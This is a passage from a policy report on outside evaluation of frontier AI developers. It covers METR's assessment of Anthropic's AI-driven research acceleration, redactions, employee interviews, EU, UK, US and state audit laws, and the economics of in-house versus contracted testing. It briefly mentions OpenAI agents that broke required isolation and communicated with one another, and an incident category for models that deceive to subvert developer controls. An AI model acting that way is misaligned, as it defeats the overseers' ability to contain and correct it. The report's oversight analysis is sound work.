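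On its *Featured Research* page, METR calls the investigation a partnership and says it accepts no payment for its risk assessment work. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September, so senators had an account from someone who did not work for OpenAI.

### A test case: is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the most ambitious evaluation done from inside a company so far, and the best test of what the public gets from one. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. This matters for safety because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

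METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Extracts from METR's text in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a small number of cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

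METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was highly uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

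The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which is below the interval. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. In a summary translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warned that the result could also understate progress, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data.

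METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess is much less certain than the estimate of the overall pace, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

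Anthropic's staff gave far larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual does not mean an equally faster company. If a researcher spends half her time on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, she needs about 54% of the time she used to, which makes her about 1.85 times as fast overall. So the polls could be accurate about particular tasks and still be compatible with METR's estimate.

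### Do Anthropic's own figures measure the same thing?

Anthropic had published its own estimate in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. According to thezvi, the estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so METR's figure of 1.9 does not contradict it. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 is a closer comparison and gave 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The two figures measure essentially the same thing with different data. Inside access therefore captured part of the acceleration that anyone working only from released models would have missed.

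In its August risk report, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the company's present with its past. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

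| Figure | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR, November | Current pace of improvement with March 2024 to October 2025, whatever the cause |
| 1.9 | METR, November | Growth of the AECI score since October 2025 with its earlier growth, including unreleased models |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | The same kind of comparison, without the newest models |
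| Below 2 | Anthropic, August risk report | Current pace of research with the pace it would have without AI |
| About 12 | Staff polls | An individual's productivity with AI and without it |

The August and November estimates can therefore both be true. METR's central figures are a doubling of the pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes the work about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). That is below Anthropic's factor of two. This is only a rough check, since METR itself was unsure of the 80%.

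In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used another measure, the amount of code merged. Anthropic had said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total effective output. He noted that others at METR disagreed. More output per researcher may not improve the models by the same proportion, since each further improvement may be harder to find.

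The wording of the August report caused a separate dispute. METR had read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the firmer public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the company thought the figure was.

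METR drew a more serious conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had similarly said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. Anthropic let METR publish both judgements, so on this record, at least, the company does not use its redaction rights to hide disagreement.

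### What the redactions removed

Anthropic instead cut a lot of evidence from a full report of about 100 pages. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the withheld material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team disagreed to some extent, so its judgement is a weaker substitute for the missing evidence.

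Readers can still examine the argument from the index about how fast Anthropic's models have improved, but the cuts leave them much less able to assess the forecast. METR said it had seen no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times as it received more information. thezvi says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. If so, outsiders are least able to check the conclusion with the most serious implications.

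Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about.

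The argument for withholding this material has some force, because a report about dangerous acceleration should not cause more of it. But data that explain why research is accelerating will nearly always be useful to a rival, so a company that withholds whatever could help rivals will remove the evidence readers most need. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell how much was removed for each reason. One solution is to show the full report to somebody who is neither a rival nor the public, and thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for it.

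This assessment overlapped with the October scheme but was not a trial of it. McCandlish said the work had begun well before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and was separate from that commitment. The terms also differed. In the assessment, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information.

| Exercise | What the company could remove | What the evaluator could say about it |
|---|---|---|
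| Four-company report, February–March 2026 | Any non-public evidence it did not approve for release | Whether missing evidence mattered to the conclusions |
| OpenAI pilot, July–August 2026 | Sensitive information, from a broad summary | Could not disclose the redactions independently |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, August–October 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
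| Anthropic's third tier, from October 2026 | Only narrow categories fixed in advance | Can object publicly, without revealing the content |

On paper, the newest terms are clearly the best for readers. The first report from the six embedded staff on a commercially sensitive subject will be a better guide to how narrow the categories are. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence, METR will at least be able to say that it disagrees. Readers still won't see that evidence, however, and METR has to weigh each public complaint against its working relationship with the company.

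### Whether employees can speak freely

Access to documents helps evaluators only if they know which documents to ask for, and employees can tell them. An engineer may know that a monitor stopped working for a week, or that a team ran an evaluation twice and reported only the second result. The files the company hands over may not include either fact.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access, according to Reuters. Existing practice falls somewhat short. METR's interviews for the November assessment covered a wide range of topics, but the range was agreed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site, which would have made it harder for an employee to approach them unnoticed.

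Privacy matters in interviews because the employee takes most of the risk. An evaluator that reveals a problem can leave with its reputation intact or even improved. The employee who pointed it out still works for the company, often under a confidentiality agreement, and may reasonably wonder whether management will regard the conversation as cooperation or as a leak. If people have lost their jobs over disclosures, or just believe they could, those with the most awkward information have the strongest reason to stay quiet. An evaluator could then hear consistent accounts from 15 people and be wrongly reassured.

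Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the embedded METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News. This should make ordinary conversations much easier, but encouragement is weaker than a written promise not to punish anyone for what they tell an evaluator. Employees would need that promise most when the information embarrasses the managers who encouraged them to share it.

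## What can governments inspect, and which outside audits do they require?

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Governments can insist on more only where a statute gives them the power, and much of their access to frontier models still depends on developers' agreement. A government can test a model itself, demand information from the developer, or require the developer to hire a private auditor. Britain and the United States test models with the developer's consent. The European Commission can compel a developer to provide information and access to a model. Illinois is the only US state to require annual outside audits, starting in 2028.

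### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory right to see a model before release, so it has to negotiate access with each developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also relies on agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. Neither body can fine a developer that stops cooperating.

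Both concentrate on national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The UK institute also studies alignment and monitorability. Most of this work has to happen after a model is nearly finished and before its launch date, which the developer sets.

No fixed rule determines who publishes the results. Developers summarise the government tests in their system cards, and the institutes sometimes publish their own accounts, as the UK institute did for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer American arrangements are harder to follow. The Trump administration promised a voluntary assessment regime in an executive order of June 2026, and MLex (2026) reports that the administration faces criticism for keeping the details private. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much a company's participation is worth.

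The GPT-6.2 Astra tests illustrate what a government tester can add. Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in hacking, while the UK institute placed the new model at the frontier. Both can be right, because a model that only matches a very capable predecessor may still be among the best in the world. But someone who knew only the first finding might relax, whereas someone who knew the second would want to know how well OpenAI protects the model. The UK institute also does not depend on OpenAI for future contracts.

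Still, the institute could not make OpenAI act on its finding. It also had no legal power to demand another test of GPT-5.5, whose final version it had been unable to test properly.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers. The act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

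The Commission normally starts by using Article 91 to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Article 93 allows it to request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

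The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. The power to fine for incorrect or incomplete answers may turn out to be very useful, because a provider facing a large fine has a strong reason to check its records before it replies. When Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about training in the 2025 pilot, METR could ask for details but could not penalise the mistake.

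The fine does not guarantee that the Commission gets complete records. The Commission has to suspect that a record is missing before it can ask for it, and officials who have never worked inside a developer may not know what that record would be called.

The EU's Code of Practice says more about outside evaluators than the act does. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test models for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

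A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment. The second is when the signatory searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

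Both exceptions are reasonable, but both start from the developer's judgement. A company that wants to avoid outside testing has an incentive to describe its new model as only slightly different from the last one. Because releases are only a couple of months apart, that description will often be plausible. The Commission can challenge it, but the model may be on the market by then.

### The audit that Illinois requires

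The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as Senate Bill 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to mandate annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The House had passed it by 110 votes to none. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, so the text the Senate passed on 21 May should be the one that became law.

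The audit duty applies to the same large developers as California's heavier duties. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The developer chooses the auditor and does not need a state body to approve the choice. It may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with frontier safety expertise.

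The auditor has to establish only whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a transparency report with each new model. The duty to report incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. On a plain reading, an auditor could therefore certify full compliance without checking whether the developer had reported its incidents.

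A developer's framework might promise biology tests before every release and set a score above which the company must add safeguards. The auditor can check whether the tests took place, whether the right people reviewed them, and whether the company acted on a high score. But the act lets the developer define its own thresholds. If the threshold is far too lenient, the auditor has no obvious ground for reporting a violation, and the recommendations it must make are about improving compliance.

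Section 10 may make the audits more substantive because, like California's statute, it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took this ban seriously would have to check whether the company's evidence supports its public claims, which is much closer to what METR does. Auditors who want a quick and predictable job will probably read it more narrowly, and the act doesn't specify how much they must check.

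The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention testing the model, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on running its own evaluation.

The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far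 as the reasons for secrecy allow. Trade secrets alone could cover a great deal, so these categories might be at least as broad as those in Anthropic's most open tier for outside evaluators.

Lawyers' accounts differ on what the state receives. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes full reports going to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act requires the developer to send them the *redacted* report, and even when they ask for access, it provides for a report "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might hold one. If the state receives only redacted reports, it will usually learn no more from the audit than the public does.

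The penalties are small. A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of revenue. Publicity may matter more than the fines. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), written for potential audit clients, warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. Such advice is ordinary, but it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write down, and audits rely heavily on written records.

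An annual audit also covers a period that has already passed, and both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra might be old by the time an auditor arrives. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the first published report may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that Illinois would make private firms judge safety without established national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that boutique firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. These firms can probably do what Section 10 most clearly requires, which is to compare a company's conduct with its own written policy. TechNet's objection is stronger if auditors must also decide whether a statement about catastrophic risk is misleading.

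Illinois will also require large developers, as California does, to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal-use risks. All frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The definition of an incident is narrow, though, and most kinds require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report July's breach of Hugging Face under that exception, since the agents communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. But its lawyers could have argued that breaking isolation did not amount to deceiving OpenAI.

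### California's auditors without an audit

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws about auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one.

The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create, by 1 January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show its qualifications, describe its proposed methods and be free of the assessed company's control. It may charge market rates as long as payment does not depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. It must also convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

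The law states that it does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also calls it a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law does provide one modest incentive. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit for that reason alone.

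AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must give the audited company a signed report and cannot negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final digest mentions no waiting period. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

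The two older frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on disclosure. Cooley confirms that neither requires an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds as close copies of those in the California and New York laws.

| Law | Who is covered | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor sees | Who receives the report |
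|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; audits only for those with revenue over $500 million | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, possibly only on the company's premises | The developer; then the state and the public, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Whoever decides to hire one | No right of access | No rule on findings; the auditor reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding |
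| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting a covered AI audit | Whoever hires a registered auditor | Not established | The audited company |
| California SB 53 | Same thresholds as Illinois | No audit required | No right of access | No audit report; the developer publishes how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to the Illinois thresholds | No audit required | Not established for voluntary evaluators | No audit report |

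Illinois therefore requires audits but does not license auditors. California will license them, though developers won't have to use them. A developer choosing its first Illinois auditor in 2028 might prefer one that California has designated, because the designation would help show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois asks for. But California's agency has until 1 January 2028 just to write the criteria, so few auditors may be designated by the time developers need to hire one for Illinois.

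MLex reports that Virginia and Connecticut have also set up working groups and pilot programmes on auditing. If several states require audits with different scopes, a developer could have to pay for several audits of the same policies. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California bills but would prefer a national standard.

### The federal bill

The main proposal for a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties would depend on a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting.

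The bill combines what Illinois and California have done separately. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long campaigned for this model, explains that the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. The bill would judge both developers and verifiers by whether they had adequately mitigated catastrophic risk, a much more demanding standard than the Illinois test of whether a company substantially followed its own framework. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent", which suggests that regulators could do little under the introduced version until a danger was close.

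CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the principle of federal audits. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that federal policymakers could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The federal bill would pre-empt state laws that impose new substantive duties on developers for frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so the Illinois audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place.

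The bill had not advanced by 10 September, according to MLex. The Illinois act already lets the state accept compliance with future federal rules in place of its own, provided that those rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. That condition would prevent weaker federal rules from replacing the state audit, unless a federal law pre-empted the Illinois act.

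### The White House Accord

For now, the closest thing to a national commitment is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, in which six technology companies voluntarily pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator. A company could claim to have kept the pledge either by hiring an auditor to spend months on its records and internal controls or by giving an evaluator a week with one model.

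The Illinois act shows how much the missing standards for evaluators would have to cover. Its drafters had to decide what competence an auditor needs, which conflicts of interest disqualify it, what documents it can see, what its report must include, how soon the public gets a copy and what a company pays for failing to comply. Some of the act's requirements are weak, but a developer and its auditor at least know the minimum. Under the Accord they have to negotiate the terms themselves, and the developer is usually in the stronger position because it can choose another evaluator.

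The pledge could still be useful. A company that has publicly promised the President to use outside auditors will find it more embarrassing to dismiss them. Safety staff may also be able to cite the pledge when colleagues want to cut outside testing to save a week. But a company that interprets the pledge very loosely faces no penalty.

### How far these measures rely on the developers' own work

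None of these measures would work well if developers stopped testing their own models. An Illinois auditor would quickly notice missing tests, since a developer without them could hardly be following its framework. But the auditor could not replace those tests, because its job is to judge work that the company's staff have done. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so the auditor may check whether the contracted evaluations took place as promised.

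The government institutes depend on the developers' engineers to supply a version of the model without safeguards and keep it running. They could test the public product without any help, but would learn much less.

The European Commission comes closest to having a substitute for the developer's own tests. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it could appoint its own experts, obtain access to a model and reach its own conclusion. The outside evaluators would then work for the Commission, and the developer would no longer choose them. But the Act reserves such evaluations for cases where the developer's documents are insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigation. In ordinary cases the Commission will read what the developer's staff have written, and the Code of Practice asks for external testing in addition to internal testing.

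California's designated auditors will have work only if someone wants to buy an audit. Illinois's compulsory audits will bring them some customers from 2028, but those companies may be tempted to save money by treating the compulsory audit as their outside review. It would be a poor substitute for a review that tests a company's conclusions. METR, for example, said publicly that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. An Illinois auditor could find that Anthropic had substantially complied after confirming only that it had published the same report on time and followed its own procedures.

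## Why would a company both make and buy the same service?

OpenAI tests in-house whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and also brings in SecureBio to test much the same thing. Companies in many industries duplicate work like this. Economists find it puzzling because the best-known theory of the firm predicts that a company will either do a job itself or hire a supplier, whichever costs less. They have studied the puzzle in factories, restaurant chains, law departments and haulage firms, but not at AI developers, so applying their findings to AI assurance is an inference.

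### Why the standard theory predicts one form

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why people work in firms, following a manager's instructions, if prices guide resources to their best use. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because a buyer has to find out the going price and negotiate a contract. A firm does the work itself when that is cheaper than finding and managing a supplier.

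Oliver Williamson turned this idea into predictions. His main variable was asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. Suppose an evaluator spends six months building test software that runs only on one developer's systems. Nobody else wants the software, so once it exists the developer can press for a lower fee. The evaluator has leverage too if the developer can't replace it before a launch. Economists call this pressure hold-up. No contract can anticipate every form of it, but if the testers are employees, a manager can settle the dispute.

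Williamson therefore expected companies to buy what suppliers can make with general-purpose assets, and to make for themselves what needs highly specific ones. Raynaud, Bigio Schnaider and Saes (2019), in *Surveying the Economics of Plural Modes of Organization*, report that many studies support this prediction. For example, Han, Corsi and Grimm (2008) found that American haulage firms with specialised equipment used self-employed drivers less.

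The theory implies that a company should either make all of a service or buy all of it, because the cost advantage is the same for every unit. Puranam, Gulati and Bhattacharya (2013), in *How Much to Make and How Much to Buy?*, point out that if buying is cheaper for the first unit, it is also cheaper for the millionth. Say a test costs $900 in-house and $1,000 outside. The company saves $100 on each test it brings in-house, so it has no reason to stop until it has brought in all of them. If the two costs are equal, the company is indifferent. That could explain why some companies make an input and others buy it, but not why one company does both.

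Researchers could long overlook companies that both make and buy the same thing because they classified each case as one or the other. In a classic 1982 study of the car industry, Monteverde and Teece counted a component as bought if the carmaker bought more than 80% of its supply. But mixing is too common to ignore. Krzeminska, Hoetker and Mellewigt (2010), in *A Concurrent Reconceptualization of Concurrent Sourcing*, cite a survey by Veugelers and Cassiman in which 73% of firms combined several ways of organising their innovation work, and more than half of those used their own staff, outside suppliers and alliances all at once. Sako, Chondrakis and Vaaler (2016), in *How Do Plural-Sourcing Firms Make and Buy?*, studied how Fortune 500 companies divide legal work between staff lawyers and law firms. Legal work is probably the closest of these cases to assurance, because it is complex, confidential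 and hard to specify in a contract.

### Plural sourcing and hybrids

Two different arrangements can look like a mixture of firm and market. In plural sourcing, a company splits the work between employees and suppliers. In a hybrid, all the work goes through one arrangement that has features of both firm and market, such as a franchise or a joint venture. Raynaud and colleagues compare markets to white and firms to black, so that a hybrid is a uniform grey and plural sourcing is white and black side by side.

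None of these economists classified AI assurance, but their definitions fit most of it fairly well.

| Arrangement | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests alongside SecureBio's | Plural sourcing | Employees and a contractor do similar work separately |
| METR's six staff inside Anthropic | Hybrid | They have nearly an employee's access, but METR employs them |
| Anthropic's assurance as a whole | Plural sourcing with a hybrid as one part | Staff, embedded evaluators and narrower contracts operate together |
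| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | A choice, but not a purchase | The developer can decline |
| The Illinois audit | A legal duty with a choice of supplier | The developer must have an audit but picks the auditor |
| A model evaluation by the European Commission | Not a sourcing decision | The Commission decides whether to do it and who does it |

A theory of what a company would choose cannot explain what a government requires, so the compulsory arrangements need separate treatment. At most, a law changes the options a company chooses from. Illinois law in effect sets a minimum amount of outside work, which makes no difference to a developer that would have bought more of the same work anyway.

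Hybrids and plural sourcing also have different causes, according to Puranam and colleagues. Hybrids suit a moderate risk of hold-up, where an ordinary contract gives too little protection and employing people directly costs too much. A moderate risk doesn't explain why a company would use two forms at once. So if more developers embed evaluators, they may only have found a better kind of outside contract. The increase wouldn't show whether they will keep combining outside work with their own.

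### Reasons to do both

A company that does some of the work itself is harder for its suppliers to mislead. Dutta and colleagues (1995) studied manufacturers that sold through both independent representatives and their own salespeople in the same local market. According to Raynaud and colleagues, the manufacturer could judge the representative against its own sales, when the representative might otherwise have blamed poor results on a difficult market. Similarly, Heide (2003) found that industrial buyers that knew less than their suppliers responded by starting to make some of the input themselves, rather than by hiring more suppliers.

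If this carries over to assurance, a developer's own biologists are useful partly because they can tell good outside testing from bad. But the comparison works best when both sides do nearly the same work because, as Krzeminska and colleagues argue, the less similar two inputs are, the harder it is to say why one did better. The conflicting outside results on GPT-6.2 Astra's biology skills were hard to interpret for this reason. To get a benchmark, a developer could ask its own staff and its contractors to run some of the same tests.

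The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Krzeminska and colleagues note that Heide and an early study by Parmigiani found more mixing where performance was hard to judge, but Parmigiani's later study did not. They suspect that researchers have treated inputs as "the same" when they were only similar, which would blur the results.

In-house capacity also makes a buyer's threat to switch more believable. Franchisors that run some of their own restaurants have shown that they could take over others. Mols and Bigio Schnaider (2023), in *Concurrent sourcing as a termination safeguard*, calculate how much in-house capacity can save a buyer. Suppose a supplier suddenly raises its price and the buyer needs a year to replace it. A buyer that already makes half of what it needs pays the higher price on only the other half. It may also need only six months to expand, which would cut the total extra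 cost to a quarter of what it would be if it bought everything. For a developer, the equivalent might be an evaluator that withdraws or makes new demands just before a launch.

The threat is often milder than replacement. Mols and Bigio Schnaider cite Bradach's finding that restaurant chains keep difficult franchisees but may stop them from opening more outlets. A developer could similarly honor an evaluator's current contract but not invite the evaluator to test the next model. In most trades this pressure encourages suppliers to do good work, but in assurance it could also make evaluators more lenient towards the developer.

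Another reason to do both is learning. Parmigiani (2007), in *Why do firms both make and buy?*, surveyed small manufacturers and found that doing both was a distinct choice rather than a halfway point between making and buying. According to Krzeminska and colleagues, her earlier work linked uncertainty about technology to doing both, which she took as a sign that companies benefit from learning through both channels. A company also needs some expertise of its own to use what outsiders know. After SecureBio reported the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI still needed engineers who could change the model's behaviour. A developer that had contracted out all its safety work might be unable to act on such a report.

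Bradach (1997) made a broader argument from restaurant chains, that company-owned and franchised restaurants make each other more valuable. Economists call this complementarity. Company-owned restaurants are good at keeping standards uniform, while franchisees respond better to local conditions. The chain can also hold each group to the other's best results, and the standard keeps rising as each tries to beat the other. The nearest parallel in assurance would be an outside team that finds eight holes in a safeguard where the in-house team had found five. The in-house team then has a reason to work out how it missed the other three.

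Other economists emphasise uncertainty. Bigio Schnaider, Menard and Saes (2018), in *Heterogeneity of plural forms*, combine it with asset specificity and test the result on agribusiness cases. Raynaud and colleagues explain that uncertainty does little harm when assets are general, because the buyer can easily change suppliers. When assets are extremely specific, the company has to do the work itself, however uncertain conditions are. Uncertainty gives it a reason to spread the work across several forms only when specificity is between these extremes. This is in tension with the claim by Puranam and colleagues that middling hazards explain hybrids and not mixtures, but the two positions are less contradictory than they look because this one also depends on uncertainty. *It takes two to tango*, a paper on food supply chains that uses the same two variables, acknowledges that very little empirical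 work has examined why these mixtures vary so much.

The best mix may also depend on the kind of uncertainty a company faces. Krzeminska and colleagues, whose working paper led to the 2013 article *Reconceptualizing plural sourcing*, propose that a company that can't easily judge performance should make and buy very similar inputs, so that it can compare them. A company facing fast-changing technology should include a hybrid in its mix and source less similar inputs, so that it learns about several approaches and does not depend on only one. The working paper derives these predictions from theory and does not test them. AI developers face both problems, so if the theory is right, they should want some outside testers who repeat the developers' own tests and others, perhaps embedded, who do something quite different.

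Companies may also mix forms as an experiment. Raynaud and colleagues report Ménard's (2013) suggestion that companies may use several forms because they don't yet know which is cheapest. This fits a field in which Anthropic is still deciding how much access to give SecureBio. Of the possible explanations, this one gives the least reason to expect the mixture to last, because a company that finds out which form is best no longer needs the others.

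### How much to make and how much to buy

These explanations say why a company might mix, but not how much work it should give to each side or when it should stop mixing. Puranam and colleagues built a model that answers both questions. Take the total amount of work as 1. The company does a share x in-house and buys the rest, y = 1 − x. The average cost of a unit of work is then:

In-house: m − k₁y + (i/2)x

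Outside: b − k₂x + (e/2)y

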